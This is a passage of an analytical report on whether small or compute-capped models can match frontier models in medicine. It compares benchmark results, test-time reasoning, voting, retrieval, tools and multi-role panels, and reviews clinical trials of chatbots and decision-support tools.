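Google also tested whether MedGemma 4B could write a full X-ray report. A radiologist specialising in the heart and chest compared its reports on 306 X-rays with the original hospital reports, while looking at the images. In 81 percent of cases, the radiologist judged that MedGemma's report would lead to the same clinical decision as the original or a better one. The reports themselves were as good as the originals or better in 68 percent of normal cases, but in only 49 percent of abnormal ones.

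The study has several weaknesses. It relied on one radiologist, who knew which reports came from the model. The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, and MedGemma had been trained on other reports from that collection, so its results could be worse at another hospital. Google also used a version from before post-training because it follows the collection's reporting style more closely.

The study didn't test any frontier models, so it can't show that a small model writes better reports than a large one. Google's older and larger Med-Gemini reached 73 percent in a similar study, but the 8-point difference could partly reflect how strictly each set of reports was judged.

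RadGraph F1 automatically compares the findings in a generated report with those in the original. MedGemma 1.5 scored 27.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.8, but the gap could come from a difference in style. The first MedGemma 4B scored 29.5 before post-training and 21.9 in Google's later test, probably in large part because post-training changed its style.

### Scans, whole slides and health records

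The first MedGemma could read only two-dimensional images. MedGemma 1.5 can take up to 85 slices from a CT or MRI scan, or up to 126 patches from a whole tissue slide. It can also mark where a body part lies on an X-ray and compare X-rays taken at different times. Google trained extra teacher models on its CT, MRI and tissue data to help develop these abilities.

| Task | Measure | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
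|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings on CT scans | % correct | 58.2 | 61.1 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Findings on MRI scans | % correct | 51.3 | 64.7 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Describing whole tissue slides | overlap in wording | 2.2 | 49.4 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| Locating anatomy on X-rays | overlap in area | 3.1 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 39.1 |
| Judging change between X-rays | % correct | 61.1 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 62.9 |
| Questions on synthetic records | % correct | 67.6 | 89.6 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
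| Questions on real discharge notes | % correct | 79.4 | 80.4 | 93.9 | 95.0 |

MedGemma 1.5, a small model, does as well as the frontier model Gemini 3 on CT scans and better on MRI. It can match the larger model here mainly because both score poorly. Half the scans in these tests have the finding in question, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

MedGemma 1.5's lead over the Gemini models on tissue slides is probably exaggerated. The score measures how closely a description's wording matches the pathologist's, and Google rewarded MedGemma 1.5 for this overlap during reinforcement learning. The Gemini models may have described some slides correctly but in different words.

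MedGemma 1.5's rise from 67.6 to 89.6 percent on health records also came from training on the same kind of question about the same kind of record. Google generated the questions from simulated patient histories, using 42 question types, and added 9,809 examples to the model's training data. On 962 questions about real discharge notes, which the model had not seen in training, its score rose by only one point, which is within the margin of error.

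Qwen3 VL 4B scored 90.6 percent on the real notes, 10 points above MedGemma 1.5. The two models have similar numbers of parameters, but Qwen's training used about nine times as much compute. Qwen would probably still fit under a 10^24 FLOP cap, and it came within 5 points of Gemini 3 Pro on this task without medical specialisation.

Specialised training can still be worthwhile when the task is fixed. Reinforcement learning on the synthetic records raised the text-only MedGemma 27B from 86.3 to 93.6 percent, slightly above o3's 92.5. MedGemma 1.5 also learned to turn laboratory reports into structured data, with an average F1 of 78 across four sets of reports. The first version averaged 60, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 88.5.

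Gaining the new skills made MedGemma 1.5 somewhat worse at others. Medical training had already lowered the first MedGemma 4B's score on MMLU-Pro, the broad academic test, and MedGemma 1.5 scored a further 5.3 points lower, at 33.8 percent. It also did worse than its predecessor on SLAKE, an older set of questions about radiology images.

### Extraction, coding and summaries

Hospitals also need models for routine text work, such as extracting facts from notes, assigning diagnosis codes and summarising a patient's stay. *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, covers 87 such tasks in nine languages. Its leaderboard had 107 models by April 2026. The table gives eight of these models' average scores over all tasks and their scores on three individual tasks, all out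 of 100.

| Model | Training compute | All tasks | Extracting side effects | Diagnosis codes | Hospital-stay summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | probably 10^24 to 10^25 | 46.7 | 63.5 | 13.0 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | presumably above 10^25 | 44.8 | 73.0 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | possibly under 10^24 | 44.5 | 65.4 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 44.3 | 72.3 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
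| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 44.2 | 64.0 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B Thinking | 2.7 × 10^23 | 43.9 | 71.2 | 2.6 | 13.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 40.8 | 72.6 | 8.9 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 39.9 | 60.0 | 9.9 | 17.2 |

Medical training helped MedGemma 27B most with extracting side effects, where it scored 12.5 points higher than Gemma 3 27B and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash. But its average over all the tasks was less than a point above Gemma 3's, and its coding score was a point lower.

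Newer general models gained more than the medical model did. Gemma 4 31B ranks first in the table, and it would have taken about 54 trillion training tokens to push its compute past 10^25 FLOP. Gemma 4 26B-A4B appears to use about 4 billion parameters per token, so it would have taken about 42 trillion tokens to pass even 10^24 FLOP. The strongest closed model in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025, so the table can't show how far these models trail the best models of late 2026.

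Diagnosis coding is the clearest weakness of the models that would fit under the lower cap. Qwen3 Next nearly equals GPT-4o's average but scores only 2.6 on diagnosis codes, against GPT-4o's 16.4. To assign a code, a model must recall an exact entry from a very long list, and a model with few parameters may have less room to store such details. Gemma 4 26B-A4B scores 12.1, however, so a model with few active parameters can do much better than Qwen3 Next. All these scores are too low for a hospital to rely on any of the models to code records unaided.

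Warner and colleagues found a wide gap between large and tiny models on questions about medical codes, which supports the same conclusion. The gap was smaller on LongHealth, which tests how well models find and sort information in long, fictional patient records. The large models averaged about 87 percent, and the smallest ones between 57 and 70 percent on its two tasks.

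## Can longer reasoning, retrieval or tools make up for less training?

A cap on training compute alone would not restrict prompting, test-time strategies, retrieval or agent pipelines, which Ren and colleagues class as training-free because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. Developers could therefore still use more compute on each answer. These methods recover part of the performance lost to a smaller training run, but they seldom close the gap with frontier models, which can use them too. Extra reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

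| Method | Mistakes it can correct | Mistakes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | A hasty conclusion or a skipped step | A missing or false fact |
| Majority vote over several answers | A random slip in one attempt | A mistake the model makes in most attempts |
| Retrieval of guidelines or papers | A missing or outdated fact | Poor judgement about what applies to the patient |
| Calculator or code | An arithmetic slip | The wrong formula or the wrong inputs |
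| Several models or roles checking one another | Fixation on an early diagnosis | A gap in knowledge that they all share |

### Longer reasoning

The gpt-oss models let users change how long they reason without changing anything else, which isolates the effect of longer reasoning. Warner and colleagues ran both model sizes at three reasoning settings on the checkable Medmarks tests and recorded the time used on H100 chips.

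| Reasoning effort | gpt-oss-20b, win rate | gpt-oss-20b, chip-hours | gpt-oss-120b, win rate | gpt-oss-120b, chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.482 | 1.05 | 0.552 | 2.59 |
| Medium | 0.520 | 2.83 | 0.577 | 5.51 |
| High | 0.536 | 22.24 | 0.587 | 39.01 |

Longer reasoning helped the smaller model more, narrowing the score gap between the two models from 0.070 at low effort to 0.050 at high effort. But the smaller model at high effort scored below the larger one at low effort while using more than eight times as many chip-hours. Going from medium to high effort took seven to eight times as many chip-hours and raised scores less than going from low to medium.

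In *m1*, a study of a family of small medical models, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B on the same 1,000 medical questions, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They found that the larger model gained more. The table compares the trained models with the originals, which were only prompted to reason step by step.

| Test | 7B before (%) | 7B after (%) | 32B before (%) | 32B after (%) |
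|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 64.5 | 71.0 | 74.9 | 83.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.2 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 25.5 |
| Average of ten test sets | 53.4 | 57.8 | 61.0 | 68.2 |

The 7B and 32B models scored almost the same on MedXpertQA before this training, but afterwards the 32B model led by 9 points. A question about the arteries of the nose suggests why. The 7B model wrote the longest reasoning but got the answer wrong because it lacked the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The 32B model had that fact and needed only short reasoning.

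Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, found instead that reasoning helped small models more than large ones. They varied how many tokens Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models could use for reasoning on 15 sets of 200 specialist questions. Reasoning improved small models by 15 to 20 percent and large ones by 5 to 10 percent, with most of the gain in the first 256 tokens. The smallest Qwen3 model still scored lower than the largest on the hardest heart-disease questions, at 45 percent compared with 62.5 percent.

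Huang and colleagues taught models to reason, while Bi and colleagues limited the reasoning of models that could already reason. For the DeepSeek models, they truncated finished chains of reasoning, which probably makes short allowances look worse than they are. Their formula for the overall trend is also unreliable because it adds 0.08 × ln(*T* + 1) to accuracy for *T* reasoning tokens, whatever the model's size. With 256 tokens, every model's score would rise by 44 percentage points.

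### Why reasoning can't add a missing fact

More reasoning stops helping beyond some length, which Huang and colleagues put at about 4,000 tokens for their models. They also inserted "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish, to make it keep reasoning. This barely changed the scores and sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In a question about a girl with fused kidneys, the model first named the right artery, then made a false claim and switched to the wrong artery. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used the same technique on general models and found that accuracy could fall as the reasoning got longer.

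Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, explain the limit with information theory. Suppose the correct answer is an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, that nobody could work out from the question. Anything the model writes comes from its parameters, the question and random choices, so

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M)

where A is the correct answer, Y is the model's output, M is the trained model, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Reasoning can bring out what M contains but can't add to it. The argument doesn't cover facts that a model could infer from others. Medicine has both kinds. A model may be able to work out why a drug lowers blood pressure from how it acts on the body, but it has to have learned the licensed dose.

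Zhao and colleagues also tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of general factual questions, without letting them look anything up. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. Longer reasoning made gpt-oss-20b guess more often. Its rate of false answers rose by 25 percentage points on one test, and 95 percent of the new false answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

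Most medical exams would hide this problem because they score a wrong guess the same as a blank. Medmarks includes a test where the model must recognise that none of the listed answers is correct, and it was one of only two tests on which higher reasoning effort did not help the gpt-oss models. A small model set to reason for longer could therefore score higher on exams while telling patients more falsehoods.

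Longer reasoning doesn't help much with images either. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that extra tokens usually didn't help on general tasks that depend on seeing rather than reasoning, and sometimes led models to describe things that weren't there. A longer answer is unlikely to help a model that can't make out a faint shadow on an X-ray.

### Majority voting

In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and a program picks the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt has a 70 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority of five is right if at least three attempts are right:

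10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Voting would raise one model's accuracy from 70 to about 84 percent but another's from 60 to only 68 percent, so the gap between them would grow from 10 points to more than 15.

In practice the attempts aren't independent, because they come from the same model with the same gaps in its knowledge. Suppose the model is right 95 percent of the time on half of the questions and 45 percent of the time on the other half. Its average is still 70 percent. With five votes, its accuracy rises to nearly 100 percent on the first half but falls to 41 percent on the second, because most attempts agree on the wrong answer. The overall score rises only to 70.3 percent.

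Voting among a model's repeated answers raises accuracy, but by much less than it would if the attempts were independent. It added 2.4 points to Meditron-70B's MedQA score. *OpenMedLM* (Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 3.1 points for Yi-34B, an open general model that scored 69.5 percent without voting. Five independent attempts at that accuracy would have added about 14 points, even if each question had only two answer options.

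Voting also needs answers that a program can count, which is much harder with free text than with lettered options. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024) rewrote 1,272 MedQA questions without their options, and the smallest models' scores dropped the most. Gains from voting on multiple-choice exams may therefore overstate what a small model could achieve in a conversation with a patient.

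### How far prompting took older open models

OpenMedLM combined voting with several other prompting methods and left the model's parameters alone. Each step raised Yi-34B's score on MedQA:

| Prompt | MedQA (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 58.4 |
| With randomly chosen sample questions and answers | 61.5 |
| With reasoning added to the sample answers | 66.6 |
| With the five most similar practice questions as samples | 69.5 |
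| With a vote over attempts that shuffle the options | 72.6 |

Yi-34B's final score beat Meditron-70B's 70.2 percent, then the best result for a medically tuned open model. Yi-34B used slightly less training compute than Meditron and had no medical training. The same prompts raised the score of Llama 2 70B, Meditron's base model, from 46.4 to 67.2 percent. But Meditron still scored higher on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, with 81.6 percent to 77.3 percent.

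GPT-4, a stronger model, also gained from this approach. OpenMedLM's prompts resemble Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers developed for GPT-4 and described in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). Yi's MedQA score rose by 14.2 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for GPT-4 with Medprompt, and the gap between the two models shrank from 23 to 17.6 points. But GPT-4's errors fell by 47 percent and Yi's by only 34 percent, so Yi went from making 2.2 times as many mistakes as GPT-4 to making 2.8 times as many.

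Frontier developers have since trained their models to do much of what Medprompt does through prompting. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) found that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, beat GPT-4 with Medprompt and had less need for elaborate prompts. Adding Medprompt-style methods to an older open model therefore gives it some of what reasoning models do by default.

### Retrieval

Retrieval gets around the limit that Zhao and colleagues describe by adding information from outside the model to the prompt. A search program finds passages related to the question, usually by comparing vectors that represent their meaning. A page from an anatomy textbook could have given the 7B model the fact about the ethmoidal artery. Retrieval should help most with rare or recent facts, which small models are most likely to lack.

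Retrieval works only if the search finds the right passage and the model uses it properly. A guideline might recommend a drug for most patients but rule it out for those with kidney disease, so the model has to notice whether the patient has kidney disease. Small models are worse at this kind of reading, as shown by their lower scores on the long patient records in Medmarks. We can't tell from the NYU comparison of OpenEvidence and UpToDate with general models how much retrieval helps, because the products' base models are unknown.

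OpenMedLM used retrieval more narrowly, to choose similar practice questions for the prompt. This added 2.9 points on MedQA. A clinic would need its own collection of solved cases to do the same.

### Calculators and code

A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong formula. Doctors often estimate how well the kidneys clear drugs as (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women. For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, the result is 28 mL per minute. If the model omits the 0.85, the calculator will correctly compute the wrong formula and return 33. Many drugs need a lower dose when clearance is below 30 mL per minute, so she could get too high a dose.

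Warner and colleagues' test of tools, in which Baichuan-M3 did badly, used 1,100 such problems from a set called MedCalc-Bench. MiniMax M2 and Olmo 3 7B were among the models that improved most with tools. Both gpt-oss models barely changed at any effort setting, and several others got worse. Warner and colleagues counted the questions that each model got right without tools and wrong with them:

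| Model | Correct answers lost with tools | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44 | Used a tool but still got a wrong answer |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | Never used a tool |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 82 | Never used a tool |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 116 | Never used a tool |
| GLM-4.7 | 219 | Answer in an unreadable format |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B Instruct | 270 | Used a tool but still got a wrong answer |

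These counts exclude questions that tools helped a model get right. The overall scores for gpt-oss hardly changed, so its gains and losses must have roughly cancelled out. The two frontier models lost the fewest correct answers, which suggests that stronger models also use tools more reliably. They still made some odd mistakes, such as Gemini rejecting a correct tool result 13 times.

Nearly half of GLM-4.7's losses were formatting errors, which better instructions or a little extra training might prevent. The software connecting the models to the tools may have discarded the OpenAI models' reasoning between steps, so their results could understate the models' abilities.

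### One model playing a panel of doctors

Microsoft gave weak and strong models the same support in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model under test receives two or three sentences about the patient and must request any other information. A second model has access to the case file and provides only the findings requested.

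Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes a single model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two object to needless expense and check the panel's work for errors. Results for OpenAI's models were as follows:

| System | Correct diagnoses (%) | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
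| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO and a spending limit | 79.9 | about $2,400 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5 | $7,184 |

Nori and colleagues report that MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several developers. Weaker models gained more, which narrowed the gap with stronger ones. Models from the DeepSeek and Llama families also benefited. For OpenAI's two strongest reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, the gain from a single panel was not statistically significant.

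MAI-DxO probably didn't close the gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o would have to gain 32.6 points to match the score o3 reached with one panel, about three times the average gain. Running several panels and combining their conclusions also gave o3 a significant improvement of 6.9 points, removing about a third of its errors, so a strong model can still benefit from more computation. The comparison may also overstate MAI-DxO's benefit, because the models working alone had only a short, basic prompt. Better instructions might have produced part of the gain without a panel.

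The panel is most useful when a model alone would settle on an early idea. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

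Since one model plays all five doctors, the panel has no knowledge that the model lacks. A panel of different models would share fewer gaps, but might still share many. In Zhang and colleagues' study of cancer decisions, a program that always picked the best of the nine models' answers would have scored only 57.9 percent.

### Time and money

Open models often need more tokens to match a frontier model. GLM-4.7 scored very close to GPT-5.2 on the checkable Medmarks tests, but it used about 2,700 tokens per answer, more than five times as many as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was running at its default medium effort, so it could have reasoned for longer.

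At $2 per H100 hour, GLM-4.7 cost $0.0077 per question, more than the cheapest frontier models. Cheaper open models, such as gpt-oss-120b at $0.0006 per question with high reasoning effort, did somewhat worse. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as the other frontier models because they generated so many reasoning tokens.

These costs are small next to the price of medical care. Running MAI-DxO with o3 cost about $0.15 in computing per case, while the study's price for a doctor's visit was $300. Delay could matter more than cost. Some models in Bi and colleagues' tests generated over 15,000 reasoning tokens for one question, which would take more than five minutes at 50 tokens per second. That may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis but not in an emergency.

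Hospitals that keep patient data on their own computers also need hardware that can run the model. Warner and colleagues ran the open models on machines with up to eight H100 chips. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed, and it had almost no effect on the scores of the Qwen3 model they tested. Using 4 bits lowered scores slightly but consistently.

Teaching a model to reason counts as training, but it can take very little compute. Huang and colleagues trained their 32B model in a few hours on 16 H100 chips. Even ten hours at full speed would use less than 6 × 10^20 FLOP, under 0.1 percent of a 10^24 cap. Answering a question takes far less. A model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K2.5, uses about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 2,700-token answer, so it could write nearly 6 billion of them with 10^24 FLOP.

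## Does a higher benchmark score mean better care?

A compute cap harms patients only if the lower test scores it causes lead to worse care. Exam scores predict moderately well how models rank on clinical tasks, but in trials, people have often failed to benefit even when a model's advice was correct. No published trial appears to have compared how a below-cap model and a frontier model affect patients' health, so nobody has measured how much a cap would harm patients in the most difficult cases.

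### What a correlation of 0.59 predicts

*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies to check whether models with higher scores on standard tests also did better on clinical tasks, such as diagnosing a patient from a description. Its main measure was Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. Of the 15 tests, MedQA had the highest coefficient with clinical performance, at 0.59. The medical exams correlated more closely with one another, at 0.79 on average.

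Squaring 0.59 gives 0.35, so a model's rank on MedQA accounts for about a third of the variation in clinical rank. Kim and Yoon also report a Kendall coefficient of 0.52, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, this means that the model with the higher MedQA score also has the higher clinical rank in 76 percent of pairs.

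Benchmark scores are probably a worse guide to care when comparing models on either side of a compute cap. Many of Kim and Yoon's pairs were very unequal, while gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.1 are only 5 points apart on MedQA. We also can't use a rank correlation to estimate how many more diagnoses a model would miss if it scored 5 points lower.

The figure of 0.59 may be too high, because 66 percent of the "clinical" evaluations were multiple-choice tests. MedQA scores predicted results well for diagnosis, treatment and medical knowledge, but much less well for communicating with patients, managing their overall care and extracting information from records. But tasks included only 3.6 models on average, and noise in such small comparisons could hide a stronger relationship.

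### What exam questions reward

A model can answer exam questions correctly without knowing the medicine. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an invented organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short description of it, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded this into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions. The tested models never saw the textbooks but averaged 63.8 percent across the English and French versions. Two physicians who answered 100 of the questions each scored 27 percent, about what guessing would give.

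The models found the right answers partly through superficial cues and test-taking strategies. Questions written by language models may contain more such cues than exam board questions, so this advantage is probably smaller on MedQA. Most differences between models were also small, although the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller Mistral 7B was roughly 12 points.

If all models are good at guessing, a small gap in exam scores can hide a larger gap in knowledge. Adjusted for random guessing, the MedQA scores of MedGemma 27B and o3 are 7 points apart. If both models guessed correctly 64 percent of the time, as models did on questions about the Glianorex, the same adjustment would lower their scores to 66 percent for MedGemma and 81 percent for o3, a gap of 16 points.

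*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found similar guessing on image questions. The Microsoft Research team removed the images from questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They also selected 175 of these questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would score 20 percent on those.

| Model | NEJM, with image (%) | NEJM, no image (%) | 175 questions, with image (%) | 175 questions, no image (%) |
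|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | – | 3.4 |

The models may have memorised some of the questions or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20 percent, which suggests it had relied on familiar combinations of options. But the three newer models scored 24 to 30 points higher with the image, so they were also using it.

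GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent because it often refused to answer without the image. A doctor would usually prefer that refusal to a confident guess, but the exam gives it no credit. Stronger models can also be less consistent than their rivals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added contradictions to 40 cases. In five of them, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement while DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max remained correct.

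### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a stronger model helps patients. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors and randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants imagined they were the patient, named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

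The three models fall on both sides of a 10^25 FLOP cap. The Llama 3 model was probably the 70B version. Command R+ has 104 billion parameters, so its training would exceed 10^24 FLOP after 1.6 trillion tokens and 10^25 after 16 trillion.

| Model | Training compute | Relevant condition, model alone (%) | Right action, model alone (%) | Relevant condition mentioned to user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
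| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 94.7 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 99.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | probably 10^24 to 10^25 | 90.8 | 55.5 | 73.2 |

People using the chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Chatbot users chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time, no better than the control group.

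GPT-4o led Llama 3 by 16 points at choosing the right action when the models worked alone, but the lead disappeared when people used them. Judging by the study's test statistics, each chatbot group was within about 2 points of the control group. With 600 responses per group, the study could have missed a difference of up to about 5 points between two chatbots, but not a 16-point difference.

Much of the accuracy was lost in the conversations between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Users added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were poor at choosing between them. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, GPT-4o told the one who said the headache had begun suddenly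 to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. These named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. These findings are a reason for caution about AgentClinic and other tests with simulated patients.

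The study used models from 2024 and common conditions, which limits what it can show about the effect of a compute cap. A newer model that asks better questions might recover some of the missing information, and the models might differ more on rare conditions.

### Trials in clinics

Clinicians may make better use of a model than patients do, because they know which findings to report. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study of the tool in routine care, which Penda ran with OpenAI and which covered 39,849 visits. Devex, a global development news organisation, reports that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16 percent and treatment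 errors by 13 percent.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of whether patients recovered better when clinicians used the tool. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

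Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. The tool might have prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one.

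In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it. But the trial found no clear change in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, which may have left less room for improvement than in other clinics.

AI Consult used GPT-4o, which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train if Epoch AI's estimate is right, so OpenAI could not have trained it under a cap at that level. Developers could still have built a similar tool under that cap, since gpt-oss-120b outscored GPT-4o on HealthBench. It is less clear whether they could have built one under a 10^24 cap, because gpt-oss-20b did not beat GPT-4o on every version of HealthBench.

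*Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026) reviews another 2026 trial, which tested PreA, a chatbot that used a smaller model. PreA interviews patients and writes a report for the specialist they are about to see. Among 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China, consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for those who used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who received usual care. Doctors' ratings of care coordination rose from 1.7 to 3.7 out of 5. But doctors in the usual-care group received only the patient's age and sex, so almost any report would have been an improvement. The trial did not measure whether diagnoses were more accurate or care was safer.

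PreA used GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. If OpenAI trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the model would need more than 11 billion active parameters to exceed 10^24 FLOP and more than 111 billion to exceed 10^25. Because OpenAI sells it as a small, cheap model, its training compute was probably below 10^25 FLOP, but it could have been above or below 10^24.

### Harmful advice in difficult cases

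GPT-4o mini did badly at managing difficult cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked a specialist for advice. Expert physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, and a model made a harmful error if it recommended a dangerous action or omitted a necessary one. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini each made about 40 severe errors across the 100 cases, while the best five systems each made 12 to 15. About three-quarters of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

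DeepSeek-R1, which a 10^25 FLOP cap would have allowed, was among those five. Wu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its MedQA score was significantly related to its safety. In a later version with newer models, safety rose with scores on other benchmarks across the full range, but this relationship did not hold among the strongest models.

By July 2026, models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. Recommending nothing would have been severely harmful in 37 percent. The choice of system can therefore matter a great deal, but training compute is only one reason systems differ. Products that looked up medical sources did better than general frontier models, whereas the NYU team found the opposite. These rates describe potential harm on selected cases, and the automatic grader often counted an action as omitted if the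 model had only implied it.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they wanted. GPT-5.4, a frontier model presumably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, improved their plans modestly. The physicians left out many of its appropriate recommendations. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's.

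### Is model strength the bottleneck?

One view is that use, access and trust limit the benefit more than the model does, so a model trained below the cap would provide most of the benefit. OpenAI makes a related argument about a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them. The strongest support comes from the Nairobi trial, where experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. They rated 92 percent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20 percent of cases and ignored it in 23 percent. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72 percent. Better use of the existing advice could have helped in many more cases than a perfect model, which could have improved the advice in at most 8 percent.

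That comparison includes only the problems GPT-4o noticed, and a stronger model might have caught others. This matters to the opposing view, which holds that rare and difficult cases cause a large share of the harm and that stronger models do best on those cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant in Nairobi with a possible heart defect. The clinician who heard the abnormal heart sound credited AI Consult and said she would have missed it on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, but one such case would barely change a clinic's average results.

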